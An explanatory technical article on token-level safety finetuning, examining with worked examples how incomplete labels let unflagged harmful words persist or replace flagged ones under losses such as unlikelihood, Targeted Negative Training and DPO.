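# Incomplete token-level labels in safety finetuning: what happens to harmful words that nobody flagged

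## What is token-level safety finetuning, and what can its labels leave out?

Token-level safety finetuning changes how a language model writes by training it on labels attached to single words or pieces of words. A person or a program marks the parts of the model's output that are insulting, threatening or otherwise unwanted. Further training then makes the model less likely to produce the marked parts. The aim is to leave the rest of its writing unchanged. Researchers have tried this on toxic language and on invented facts in summaries. The labels can miss unwanted words, however. If they cover "idiot" but not "moron", nothing in the training data counts against "moron", and any change in how often the model uses it is a side effect of the rest of the training.

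### Tokens, prefixes and labels

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To use invented numbers, after "What a complete", a model might give "mess" 25%, "idiot" 20% and "moron" 10%, and spread the other 45% over thousands of tokens. The probabilities add up to 100%, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others. "Idiot" and "moron" are near-synonyms here, meaning that either would do the same harm in the same place in the sentence.

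Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The ordinary loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Pretraining does this over an enormous corpus, and finetuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

Most finetuning on human judgements applies each judgement to a whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, people rank two or more outputs, and a second model learns from the rankings to give each output a single score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, argued that people struggle to rank outputs that mix several different faults, and that a single score doesn't show where those faults are. A span label locates a fault by marking the words that contain it. In an example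 from *You Only Prompt Once* (2023), a paper on detecting toxic content, the labels mark "imbeciles" and "jerk" in an abusive sentence and leave the words around them unmarked.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, wrote down a general form for training on such marks. Each token $x_i$ carries a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is not, and the loss treats the two groups differently:

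$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[ \mathbb{1}(l_i = 1)\, f(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \mathbb{1}(l_i = 0)\, \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \right]$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the prefix and $p$ is the model's probability. Setting $f$ to zero gives loss masking, where the flagged token stays in the context but the model isn't trained to produce it. Setting $f$ to $\log(1-p)$ gives the unlikelihood loss, which lowers the flagged token's probability. Wang and colleagues built this form of loss for pretraining, but it also works for finetuning.

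A harmful token that the annotation missed has label 0, so the formula's second term treats "moron" exactly as it treats "the", and training makes "moron" *more* likely after that prefix. Other losses keep an unflagged token near its old probability, but they aren't designed to lower it either.

Newer methods change either what the model is trained to do at a flagged position or how tokens get flagged. *A2D* (2025) trains diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out positions in any order, to produce an end-of-text marker at any blank inside a harmful span. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) rates tokens without human labels. It trains one copy of the model on harmful patterns and another on the useful task, then rates each token by the difference between the two copies' losses on it.

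### Why not just delete the bad texts?

The older remedy was to remove any text with harmful content and train on the rest. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, called this coarse. Usually only some of a text's tokens make it bad, so deleting the whole text also deletes acceptable language. Language that tends to appear near insults, including discussion of the people insulted, then becomes rare in the training data.

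Filtering toxic documents out of training data can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) filtered C4, a large web corpus, with a commercial toxicity classifier. Only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher, the usual cutoff for "toxic", but the three filters used much stricter thresholds and kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. A model trained on the smallest version predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Prediction worsened more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) found a similar loss of quality on African-American English after detoxification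 and traced it to biased toxicity data.

Finetuning on filtered data has a related problem. Zhang and colleagues took a small summarisation model that invented details in 21.3% of its summaries, according to an automatic check. Finetuning it on examples without invented details changed more than 93% of the summaries but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. One of their token-level losses changed about as many summaries and lowered the rate to 3.7%. On a larger model, finetuning on filtered data lowered the rate only from 25.4% to 22.9%.

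The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. They filtered the same corpus by document and by token at a range of thresholds. When medical prediction was equally degraded, the token-filtered models retained more biology knowledge. They attribute this to unwanted material often appearing in short stretches. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English pages that quoted a few French phrases. A document filter can catch every such stretch only by discarding a lot of harmless text. This result supports token labels in safety finetuning only by analogy, because the study filtered medical knowledge rather than insults and tested pretraining rather than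 finetuning.

Deletion also makes a model worse at recognising abuse, because it has never seen any. Wang and colleagues found that a model with almost no exposure to toxic text produced the least of it but was also the worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Adding only the harmless sentences from toxic Reddit threads did not help, but keeping the toxic sentences as context while masking their loss did.

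These complaints still apply to current pretraining filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to review 500 web sentences, and the annotators would have kept 88.5% of what those filters flagged. The sample over-represents, by design, sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure does not describe the web at large.

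Zhang and colleagues argue that marking individual words adds little work, because an annotator who decides that a response "has offensive language" has generally found the offensive language already. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that highlighting liked and disliked spans in a pair of responses, with reasons, took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for simply choosing the better one. But their annotators did not have to mark every fault. Partial marking suits their method, which rewrites the marked spans, but it is much less suited to a loss that treats every unmarked token as acceptable.

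### How labels miss things

Labels come from people who highlight harmful words by hand, from span classifiers that learn from such highlights to mark new text, and from word lists that flag every occurrence of their entries, whatever the context. Zhang and colleagues used a span classifier to label toxic output.

Some recent systems derive token labels from a label on the whole response. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's models for checking other models' output, gives the difficulty of collecting token labels as the reason. The procedure cuts a response off after each token, has several language models continue it, and judges the continuations. At the first token where enough continuations are unsafe, it gives that token and all later ones the label of the whole response. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) uses a cruder rule that labels every word in a harmful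 response as harmful except function words. This rule beat the alternatives in the paper's preliminary test. Both papers use their labels to train monitors that check a model's output. If the labels were used to train the model itself, they would probably cover most of the harmful words in the marked stretch, along with a great many harmless ones.

So labels can miss harmful tokens or flag harmless ones. Suppose a model's responses contain ten insults, six of them "idiot" and four "moron", each a single token. A word list that includes "idiot" but not "moron" flags the first kind and misses the four "moron" tokens. It also flags two harmless mentions of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*.

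- **Coverage** is the share of truly harmful tokens that the annotation flags: 6 of 10, or 60%. Machine-learning papers usually call this recall.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged tokens that are truly harmful: 6 of 8, or 75%.

Quite different labels can score the same 60%. The word list misses "moron" every time. A tired annotator who overlooked four insults at random would also score 60%, but would probably still flag some uses of "moron", so training would have at least some signal against the word.

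Marking a token also differs from marking a word in a subtler way. A label marks a token as unacceptable after a particular prefix, but a long word may span several tokens, and the first could also begin something harmless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and, for simplicity, treat an unwanted phrase as unwanted from its first token, which they consider reasonable as long as good replacements don't start with the same token.

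### What may take the flagged word's place

Zhang and colleagues' method, Targeted Negative Training (TNT), sets flagged tokens to zero probability and otherwise holds the model to its original distribution. They list as a limitation that TNT acts only on the negatives someone has specified, and that it "could increase the presence of other similar bad words" that were in the model's output but not flagged. They raise this as a possibility and don't measure it. Their toxicity experiment was poorly suited to measuring it, because the same classifier marked the training data and scored the finetuned models, so an insult it cannot recognise would go uncounted both before and after finetuning.

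The paper gives an example of a flagged word being replaced. The model has to answer a comment in an online thread where someone apologises to a user called "_oldgit_gittinolder" for "a feeble attempt at humor". The original model answers "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll", and the classifier flags "troll". After finetuning with one version of the TNT loss, the answer becomes "I'm sorry, but I'm not a joker", and with another version it becomes "I'm sorry, but I'm not a 'oldgit'".

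Neither replacement is clearly harmful. "Joker" fits the talk of humour and is harmless here, though it could be a put-down in a different sentence. "Oldgit" repeats part of the user name, but "git" is also a mild British insult, so the reply could pass for a friendly echo or a jab. The original flag is also debatable, since the model was denying being a troll. Zhang and colleagues print the example to show that a rival loss inserts stray question marks into the text. It also shows that something else takes the place of a flagged word, but not how often the replacement is another insult.

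Three things can happen to an unflagged word like "moron," as the ten insults from before can illustrate. Suppose finetuning removes all six "idiots" and the model then answers the same prompts again.

After training, "moron" may still appear four times. This is residual behaviour, harmful output that survives training because nobody flagged it. Or "moron" may appear seven times, because it has replaced "idiot" in some places. This is substitution, which is different from likelihood displacement, a failure of training on preferred and rejected answers in which the preferred answer itself loses probability. Or "moron" may fall along with "idiot" and appear once, because the update also affected words that the model uses in similar ways.

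Spillover does happen within penalised sentences. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, trained a dialogue model against malicious sentences and found that almost every word in those sentences lost probability, when ideally only the key words would have. In "i shall take my revenge", for example, they would have preferred to penalise only "take my revenge". This finding doesn't cover near-synonyms that never appeared in the penalised sentences.

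In the invented count, the total number of insults falls from ten to four, seven or one. Even substitution lowers the total, unless "moron" replaces all six of the listed insults and the total stays at ten. Anyone who checked with the original word list would count six insults before training and none after in every case.

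## Where does the probability go when only some harmful words are flagged?

When training suppresses the flagged word "idiot", the effect on an unflagged word like "moron" depends first on the loss. Some losses don't specify which tokens gain the probability removed from a flagged token, while Targeted Negative Training (TNT) specifies exactly where it goes.

Suppose that after "You absolute", a model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.30 and "moron" 0.10. Sixty acceptable words, including "legend", have 0.01 each, or 0.60 in total. The annotation flags "idiot" but misses "moron". These numbers are invented, and the calculations below all use them, so the results are illustrations and don't come from any paper.

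### Losses that only push down

Negative likelihood is ordinary training in reverse. He and Glass used it against malicious replies in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. The unlikelihood loss comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, who wanted to stop language models repeating themselves. For a flagged token $x$, the two losses are

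$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NL}} = \log p(x \mid \text{prefix}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(x \mid \text{prefix})\bigr)$$

When "idiot" has a probability of 30%, the negative likelihood loss is −1.2. It falls to −4.6 at 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, and because it has no minimum, training can always reduce it further. The unlikelihood loss starts at 0.36, has already fallen to 0.01 at 1%, and cannot go below zero.

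Neither formula contains the probability of any other token. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that moved all the freed probability onto one word would score the same as a model that spread it over the whole vocabulary. The entire 0.30 could go to "moron" without changing either loss.

However, the gradient boosts some tokens more than others. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. One training step with either loss lowers the flagged token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. In the example, the logit of "moron" rises ten times as much as that of "legend".

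Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived the same pattern for a closely related penalty on the tokens of wrong answers to maths problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model only by penalising its wrong answers, and the share of problems it solved at the first attempt on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. They attribute the gain to probability moving to other answers that were already likely under the model. In safety finetuning, the same shift can make an unflagged insult more likely, such as "moron" after "You absolute".

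A token's probability can still fall when its logit rises, because the other logits rise too. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, worked out the condition while studying how a small model learns from a larger one's feedback on each token. After a small step against one token, another token gains probability only if its current probability is above

$$\tau = \sum_b p_b^2 - p_{\text{flagged}}$$

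In the example, the squared probabilities add up to 0.106, so $\tau$ is −0.194 and every other word gains probability. This always happens when the flagged token is the most probable one, because the sum of the squares can't exceed the largest probability. Otherwise, some unflagged words can lose probability too. If "legend" alone had the whole 0.60, $\tau$ would be 0.16, and "moron", at 0.10, would at first fall along with "idiot" while "legend" gained.

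Over many training steps, the advantage of the more probable words grows. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect", in which most of the probability removed from a penalised output goes to whichever other output the model was most confident in. The effect is stronger when the penalised output is already unlikely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for positions where a few tokens hold nearly all the probability.

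After many small training steps in this example, "idiot" has fallen to 1% and "moron" has risen from 10% to about 23%. The total is then 24%, still well below the original 40%. But if training continues until "idiot" is at about 0.05%, "moron" reaches about 40% and the whole reduction in the total is lost. Negative likelihood and unlikelihood follow the same path here because their gradients point in the same direction, but unlikelihood slows almost to a stop as "idiot" becomes rare, while negative likelihood continues to push it down at full strength.

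This calculation treats only one position. A real model uses the same parameters at every position, so updates interfere with each other. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that when they trained on many positions at once, a token's probability moved in the direction of its own feedback only about half the time.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on making models forget sensitive material, makes the same criticism of negative likelihood. It argues from theory that the loss preserves the ratios between logits and is therefore "vulnerable to synonym substitution". The gradient above suggests a slightly worse outcome in the example, because the gap between "moron" and the rarer acceptable words widens.

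Flagging both words is safer, but not completely safe under unlikelihood training. According to *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022), the unlikelihood gradient promotes unlabeled tokens and may push a flagged token either up or down. It can push a flagged token up when several tokens are flagged at the same position and another of them has most of the probability.

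### Why adding ordinary training doesn't fix the flagged position

In practice, researchers combine these losses with ordinary likelihood training. He and Glass needed it to preserve the model's performance. They also had to exempt six very common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty, because words that appeared often in the malicious sentences were losing probability in normal text too. Zhang and colleagues found that without ordinary training on the unflagged tokens, their model produced only disfluent text after a few steps.

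Where the probability goes depends on whether ordinary training is applied at the same position as the penalty, as Welleck and colleagues did. Their training text contained the correct next word, so each step raised that word's probability and lowered the probability of words that would be repetitions. With the two terms weighted equally and one penalised word, the gradient raises the remaining words' probabilities only if the penalised word has more than half the probability. Otherwise it lowers them, and the correct word gains the probability they lose.

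When the training text is a model's own output with the insults flagged, it doesn't include the words the model should have used instead of insults such as "idiot". As Zhang and colleagues note, ordinary training can then act only at the other positions, so it still doesn't determine which words gain the probability taken from the flagged ones.

### TNT's target

TNT fills this gap without asking anyone for a correction. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and uses it to compute a complete target for every position in the training text:

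1. Run the original model over the text to get its probability for every token at every position.
2. Where the annotation flags a token, set that token's probability to zero.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities at that position by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.
4. Where the annotation flags nothing, use the original probabilities unchanged.

Training then moves the new model towards these targets. If $p^o$ is the original model's probability and $F$ is the probability it gave to the flagged tokens at a position, the target is

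$$p^{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is flagged} \\[2pt] \dfrac{p^o(x)}{1-F} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues chose this target because, of all the distributions that give the flagged tokens zero probability, it is the closest to the original by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Sampling from it is equivalent to drawing a token from the original model and redrawing until the token is not flagged.

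The loss adds up the distance from the target over all positions $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TNT}} = \sum_t w_t \, D\bigl(p^{\text{new}}_t,\, p_t\bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of the model in training, $D$ is a KL divergence, and the weight $w_t$ is $\alpha$ at flagged positions and 1 elsewhere. Raising $\alpha$ makes removing flagged tokens more important relative to keeping everything else unchanged.

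KL divergence can be computed in two directions, and the choice affects how strongly training pushes the model toward the target. The forward version averages over the target distribution, while the reverse version averages over the distribution of the model being trained, so it penalizes any probability the model still gives to a flagged token. At the start of training in the example, the loss at the flagged position is about 0.36 for the forward version and about 3.5 for the reverse. The reverse value uses the constant of one in a million that Zhang and colleagues add to the target to keep the reverse loss finite.

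Each variant's name gives the loss used at flagged positions, then the loss used at unflagged ones. TNFF uses forward KL at both, TNRR uses reverse KL at both, and TNRF uses reverse KL at flagged positions and forward KL at unflagged ones. TNFLL and TNRLL use ordinary log-likelihood at unflagged positions.

Similar targets have since appeared in work on making models forget. *Unilogit* (2025) lowers the unwanted token to the probability it would have if every token were equally likely, and keeps the targets for other tokens close to the model's own outputs. It recomputes the targets from the current model during training, whereas TNT always uses the original model. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses unwanted knowledge during pretraining, includes a version that changes only the unwanted token's logit in the same way. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the equal-likelihood probability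 is practically zero, so the following arithmetic applies to these targets too.

### What renormalisation does to the unflagged word

After TNT sets the probability of "idiot" to zero, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.70. Dividing each by 0.70 raises "moron" from 0.10 to 0.143 and the acceptable words together from 0.60 to 0.857. The chance of an insult falls from 0.40 to 0.143. But "moron" is 43% more likely than before, so a model that matched TNT's target perfectly would still show substitution at this position.

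The same happens with any numbers. Let $F$ be the flagged harmful probability and $U$ the unflagged harmful probability. Harm at the position goes from $F + U$ to $U/(1-F)$, and each unflagged word, harmful or not, rises by the factor $1/(1-F)$. The size of the improvement is

$$(F+U) - \frac{U}{1-F} = \frac{F\,(1-F-U)}{1-F}$$

This is positive whenever $F$ is above zero and at least one acceptable word has nonzero probability. The table keeps the total harmful probability at 0.40 and varies how much of it the annotation flags.

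| Flagged harm ($F$) | Unflagged harm ($U$) | Total harm after | Rise in each unflagged word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 43% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.368 | 5% |

When the flags cover only a small part of the harmful probability, as in the last row, the total barely changes, and the unflagged words gain little because there is little probability to redistribute. A large rise in near-synonyms can therefore accompany a large overall improvement, and a small rise may only mean that the annotation missed most of the harm.

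These totals count every harmful word equally. Suppose instead that the unflagged word is $s$ times as bad as the flagged one. Weighted harm goes from $F + sU$ to $sU/(1-F)$, which is a rise if

$$s > \frac{1-F}{U}$$

In the first example, the threshold is 0.70/0.10, or 7. When the model discards "idiot" and redraws, it gets "moron" one time in seven, so "moron" would have to be seven times as bad as "idiot" to cancel the benefit. That is hard to believe of these two words, but easier to believe if the flagged word is a mild insult and the unflagged one is a racial slur. With $F = 0.05$ and $U = 0.35$, the threshold is only 2.7.

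The arithmetic assumes that the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, but many systems use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. TNT's target keeps the unflagged words in their original order, so when it removes the top word, the second most probable word becomes the top one. In the example, that word is "moron", at 0.143 against about 0.014 for each acceptable word. A greedy model would go from always writing "idiot" to always writing "moron", so it would produce just as many insults at that position. If "legend" had been the second most probable word, the model would have produced no insults there.

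### A perfect annotator can't flag a word the model didn't write

So far, "moron" has been unflagged because the annotator missed it, but even a perfect annotator would usually leave it unflagged. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the original model writes a response, and the annotator then marks the bad tokens in it. The response contains only one token at each position. If the model wrote "idiot", a perfect annotator flags "idiot" but never sees "moron", which the model gave some probability but didn't write.

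A problem also arises when the model writes a harmless word, such as "legend". The annotator rightly flags nothing, so TNT's target for that position is the original distribution, with "idiot" still at 0.30 and "moron" still at 0.10. TNT therefore trains the model to keep those probabilities. If the training text comes from greedy decoding, harmful words ranked second or lower never appear in it, but a user who samples from the model could still get them.

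Coverage can mean the share of harmful tokens in the text that are flagged, or the share of harmful probability at a position that is flagged. An annotation may flag every harmful token in the text, for 100% coverage in the first sense, and still flag only 0.30 of the 0.40 harmful probability at a position, for 75% coverage in the second. The arithmetic above uses the second sense.

The limit comes from how the labels are collected, since TNT's formula allows any number of flagged tokens at a position. Zhang and colleagues mention that labels could also come from negatives specified in advance or from classifiers that judge a prefix as it grows. Either could flag "moron" at a position where the model had written "idiot". Their experiments relied on marks in existing text, however, so they have the same limit. Further rounds of generating text and flagging it would reveal some of the harmful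 alternatives that were not flagged.

### When the unflagged word is in the training text

The annotation can also miss a "moron" that the model *did* write. Here the losses differ more sharply, because they treat unflagged text differently.

| Training method | Flagged "idiot" in the text | Unflagged "moron" in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood or unlikelihood, with log-likelihood elsewhere | Pushes it down | Reinforces it |
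| TNFF, TNRR or TNRF | Aims for zero | Holds it at its original probability |
| TNFLL or TNRLL | Aims for zero | Reinforces it |
| Loss masking, with log-likelihood elsewhere | Gives no signal at that position | Reinforces it, as with any normal word |

How much log-likelihood training raises the probability of an unflagged insult depends on how the training text was generated. If it came from greedy decoding, repeated training can push the probability of "moron" well above its original value, towards certainty. Text sampled at random is less dangerous because "moron" follows "You absolute" in about a tenth of the samples, and training on the other words that appear there partly offsets the increase.

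Loss masking doesn't entirely avoid redistribution, even though it never pushes a flagged word down. If we draw many samples from the original model after the same prefix and mask the loss wherever "idiot" appears, one in seven of the remaining samples contains "moron". Log-likelihood training moves the model towards that share, so with enough samples, masking has the same target as TNT, with "moron" at 0.143. With only a few samples per prefix, or with text that people wrote, the outcome depends on which words the text contains.

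Wang and colleagues deliberately left a large amount of possibly harmful text unflagged. A classifier scored each sentence in their toxic Reddit data from 0 to 1. For the masked version of their method, they flagged all 115 million tokens in sentences scoring above 0.0001. For the unlikelihood version, they flagged only the 34 million tokens in sentences scoring above 0.99, because penalising the doubtful sentences made the model slightly worse. That version trained on the other 81 million "possibly toxic" tokens as ordinary text. Many were surely harmless, but training reinforced any insult among them just as it did the surrounding words.

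### What the TNT experiments measured

The experiments date from 2024 and used models that are tiny by current standards, mainly T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset and another to reply to online comments from Civil Comments. Each model wrote outputs for its training inputs, and automatic tools flagged the unwanted spans. In summaries, the tool flagged names and other entities that did not appear in the article. They then finetuned each model with each loss and compared the finetuned model's greedy outputs on the test inputs with the original model's.

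For each loss, they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 10,000. The table shows the comment-reply results for settings that cut toxic outputs by at least 75%. BLEU measures word overlap with the original model's outputs, and a score of 100 means the outputs are identical.

| Loss | Toxic outputs | BLEU | Outputs left unchanged | Outputs with stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.18% | 100 | 100% | 4 |
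| Negative likelihood | 1.82% | 13.6 | 2.1% | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.68% | 37.1 | 20.4% | 1,122 |
| TNRLL | 1.95% | 39.2 | 22.9% | 1 |
| TNFF | 1.90% | 61.1 | 40.1% | 3 |
| TNRF | 1.04% | 60.2 | 39.6% | 3 |

TNRF removed more toxicity than unlikelihood and changed the outputs less. The 1,122 stray mid-sentence question marks are the clearest sign that unlikelihood leaves the freed probability uncontrolled. TNRLL isolates the cause fairly well because it uses ordinary log-likelihood at unflagged positions, as the unlikelihood setup does, and differs only at the flagged ones. Its BLEU score was barely better than that of unlikelihood, but it produced almost no stray question marks. The target at the flagged positions therefore accounts for the cleaner text, and matching the full original distribution everywhere else accounts for most of TNRF's extra similarity to the original outputs.

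TNT had less of an advantage on summaries. TNRLL is the only TNT variant in the comparison at a 75% cut in invented details, and its BLEU score was 49.2, against 50.3 for unlikelihood. However, it wrote stray question marks in fewer outputs, 67 against 324 for unlikelihood. Negative likelihood repeated words in 1,297 outputs, compared with 76 for the original model. In one summary, it wrote that the airline Aer Lingus "is to stop flying to the the the" and kept repeating the word. TNFLL handled the same article well by replacing the flagged place names with "the two countries", so a substitute can be a good result.

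Zhang and colleagues repeated the summary experiment on a 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM-2, a Google model. For cuts of up to about 50%, TNT kept the outputs closer to the original than the older losses did. TNT had difficulty cutting more than that, while the older losses cut more but damaged the text. A model that falls short of the target this way still gives flagged tokens some probability, so the renormalised figures describe TNT's target and may not match a trained model's behaviour.

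Every method disturbed the model more for the same reduction in toxicity when Zhang and colleagues trained it on labelled comments written by people than when they trained it on its own outputs. A model's own outputs contain the prefixes that are likely to recur.

These results put a loose limit on how often the finetuned models replaced a flagged insult with a different one. The toxicity classifier scored outputs regardless of which words were flagged in training, so any replacement insult it could detect would have made the output count as toxic. With TNRF, only 1.04% of outputs were toxic for any reason. Under greedy decoding, the replacement words were therefore rarely insults the classifier could detect, either because the next most likely word was usually harmless or because training also lowered the probability of similar insults.

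Zhang and colleagues raised the near-synonym risk but didn't measure it. They didn't count individual words before and after training, or compare how often the different losses led to a new insult. The stray question marks don't show which loss carries more of this risk. Unlikelihood sent some of its freed probability to junk, which hurts fluency but isn't insulting, while TNT sends it to words that were plausible under the original model, some of which may be insults.

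## Does training against one word also suppress words like it?

Training against "idiot" can also lower the probability of "moron", because a language model represents similar words with similar lists of numbers, and an update that makes one word less likely tends to make similar words less likely too. This can make the model less likely to replace a flagged word with a similar unflagged one, which may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found so few toxic replies after TNT.

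### How one update moves several words

The earlier calculations let each word's logit move independently, but in a real model the logits are linked. The model reads the prefix and computes a vector called the hidden state, $h$. Every word has its own output vector $w$, and its logit is the inner product $w \cdot h$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A change in $h$ therefore changes every logit at once, and words with similar output vectors get similar changes.

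Take one unlikelihood step on $h$ with the output vectors held fixed. If $k$ is the flagged word, the loss is $-\log(1-p_k)$. Its derivative is $p_k$ for the flagged word's logit and $-p_k p_j/(1-p_k)$ for the logit of any other word $j$. Multiplying each derivative by that word's output vector and adding them up gives

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = p_k\,(w_k - m), \qquad m = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{p_j}{1-p_k}\, w_j$$

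where $m$ is the average of the other words' vectors, weighted by probability. A step of size $\eta$ goes against this gradient, so the logit of any word $s$ changes by

$$\Delta z_s = -\eta\, p_k\; w_s \cdot (w_k - m)$$

We now give each word from the earlier example a two-dimensional vector, and add a fixed offset to each logit so that the probabilities match the stated ones. The acceptable words all share one vector, and $m$ is about (0.13, 0.87).

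| Word | Output vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" (flagged) | (1, 0) | 0.30 | −0.26η | −0.10η |
| "moron" (unflagged) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | −0.21η | −0.03η |
| Acceptable words | (0, 1) | 0.60 in total | +0.26η | +0.12η |

In this invented example, "moron" falls proportionally almost as fast as "idiot". If the steps continue until "idiot" is at 1%, "moron" is at about 0.5%. When the logits moved independently, "moron" had risen to about 23% by the same point. The formula gives that earlier result when all the output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the similarity between the vectors accounts for the whole difference.

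Suppression carries over only when the words' vectors are fairly similar. If the vector for "moron" were (0.2, 0.8), closer to the acceptable words than to "idiot", its probability would rise. Real training also changes more than $h$. If it updates the output vectors too, that update pushes up each unflagged word in proportion to its probability, which is the substitution force described earlier. The formula gives the direction of only one of the several forces that together determine a real model's behaviour.

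Because of shared vectors, a missed label can also weaken or undo the effect of correct ones. If the training text contains an unflagged "moron" after the same prefix, ordinary likelihood training reinforces it. One such step on $h$ raises the logit of "idiot" by 0.51η, about twice as much as the unlikelihood step lowered it.

On the first step, the forward version of TNT's loss has exactly the same gradient at the flagged position as unlikelihood, so the probability of "moron" initially falls under both. Unlikelihood then has almost no gradient left once "idiot" is rare, regardless of how probable "moron" is. TNT's target raises "moron" from 0.10 to 0.143, so its loss stays above zero until the model has pushed "moron" back up past its original level. Further training under TNT therefore corrects the carry-over, and the more closely the model fits the target, the more fully it substitutes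 words like "moron" for "idiot".

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) uses a target similar to TNT's and by default gives the unwanted token zero probability. When the target was recomputed from the model as it changed during training, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. The method therefore always builds the target from the initial model, as TNT does.

### Why preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

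The same geometry explains a stranger failure in preference training, in which the preferred response becomes less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to widen the gap between their log probabilities relative to the gap in the original model. Both responses can become less likely during this training, as long as the log probability of the rejected one falls further.

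In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". In their simplest test, they trained a model on a single prompt, a statement it had to agree or disagree with in one token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No" and "Never" more likely.

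Their analysis, like the derivation above, treats the hidden state as something that training can change directly. For a preferred token $y^+$ and a rejected token $y^-$, they show that the log probability of any other token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$w_z \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

plus an amount that is the same for every $z$. "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and the subtraction cancels it. What remains may have little to do with disagreement, and "Yes" can happen to lie in that direction.

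In the two-dimensional example, preferring "legend" to "idiot" gives "moron" a push of −0.8. If the preferred word were a milder insult at (0.8, 0.2), the push would be only −0.16. Replacing an insult with a similar word would therefore suppress other insults much less than replacing it with a quite different one.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, write two responses to each unsafe prompt. They then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals, without rewarding helpfulness. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models' rates fell similarly on test prompts.

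To find the pairs responsible, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each response, add up the hidden states that the model computes just before each of its tokens, and call the sums $H^+$ and $H^-$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues sorted a general preference dataset by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores. Similarity in wording, measured by edit distance, didn't predict the size of this drop.

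They then kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting the scores for length because longer rejected responses tend to score higher. Training on these pairs prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding ordinary likelihood training did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals drop again.

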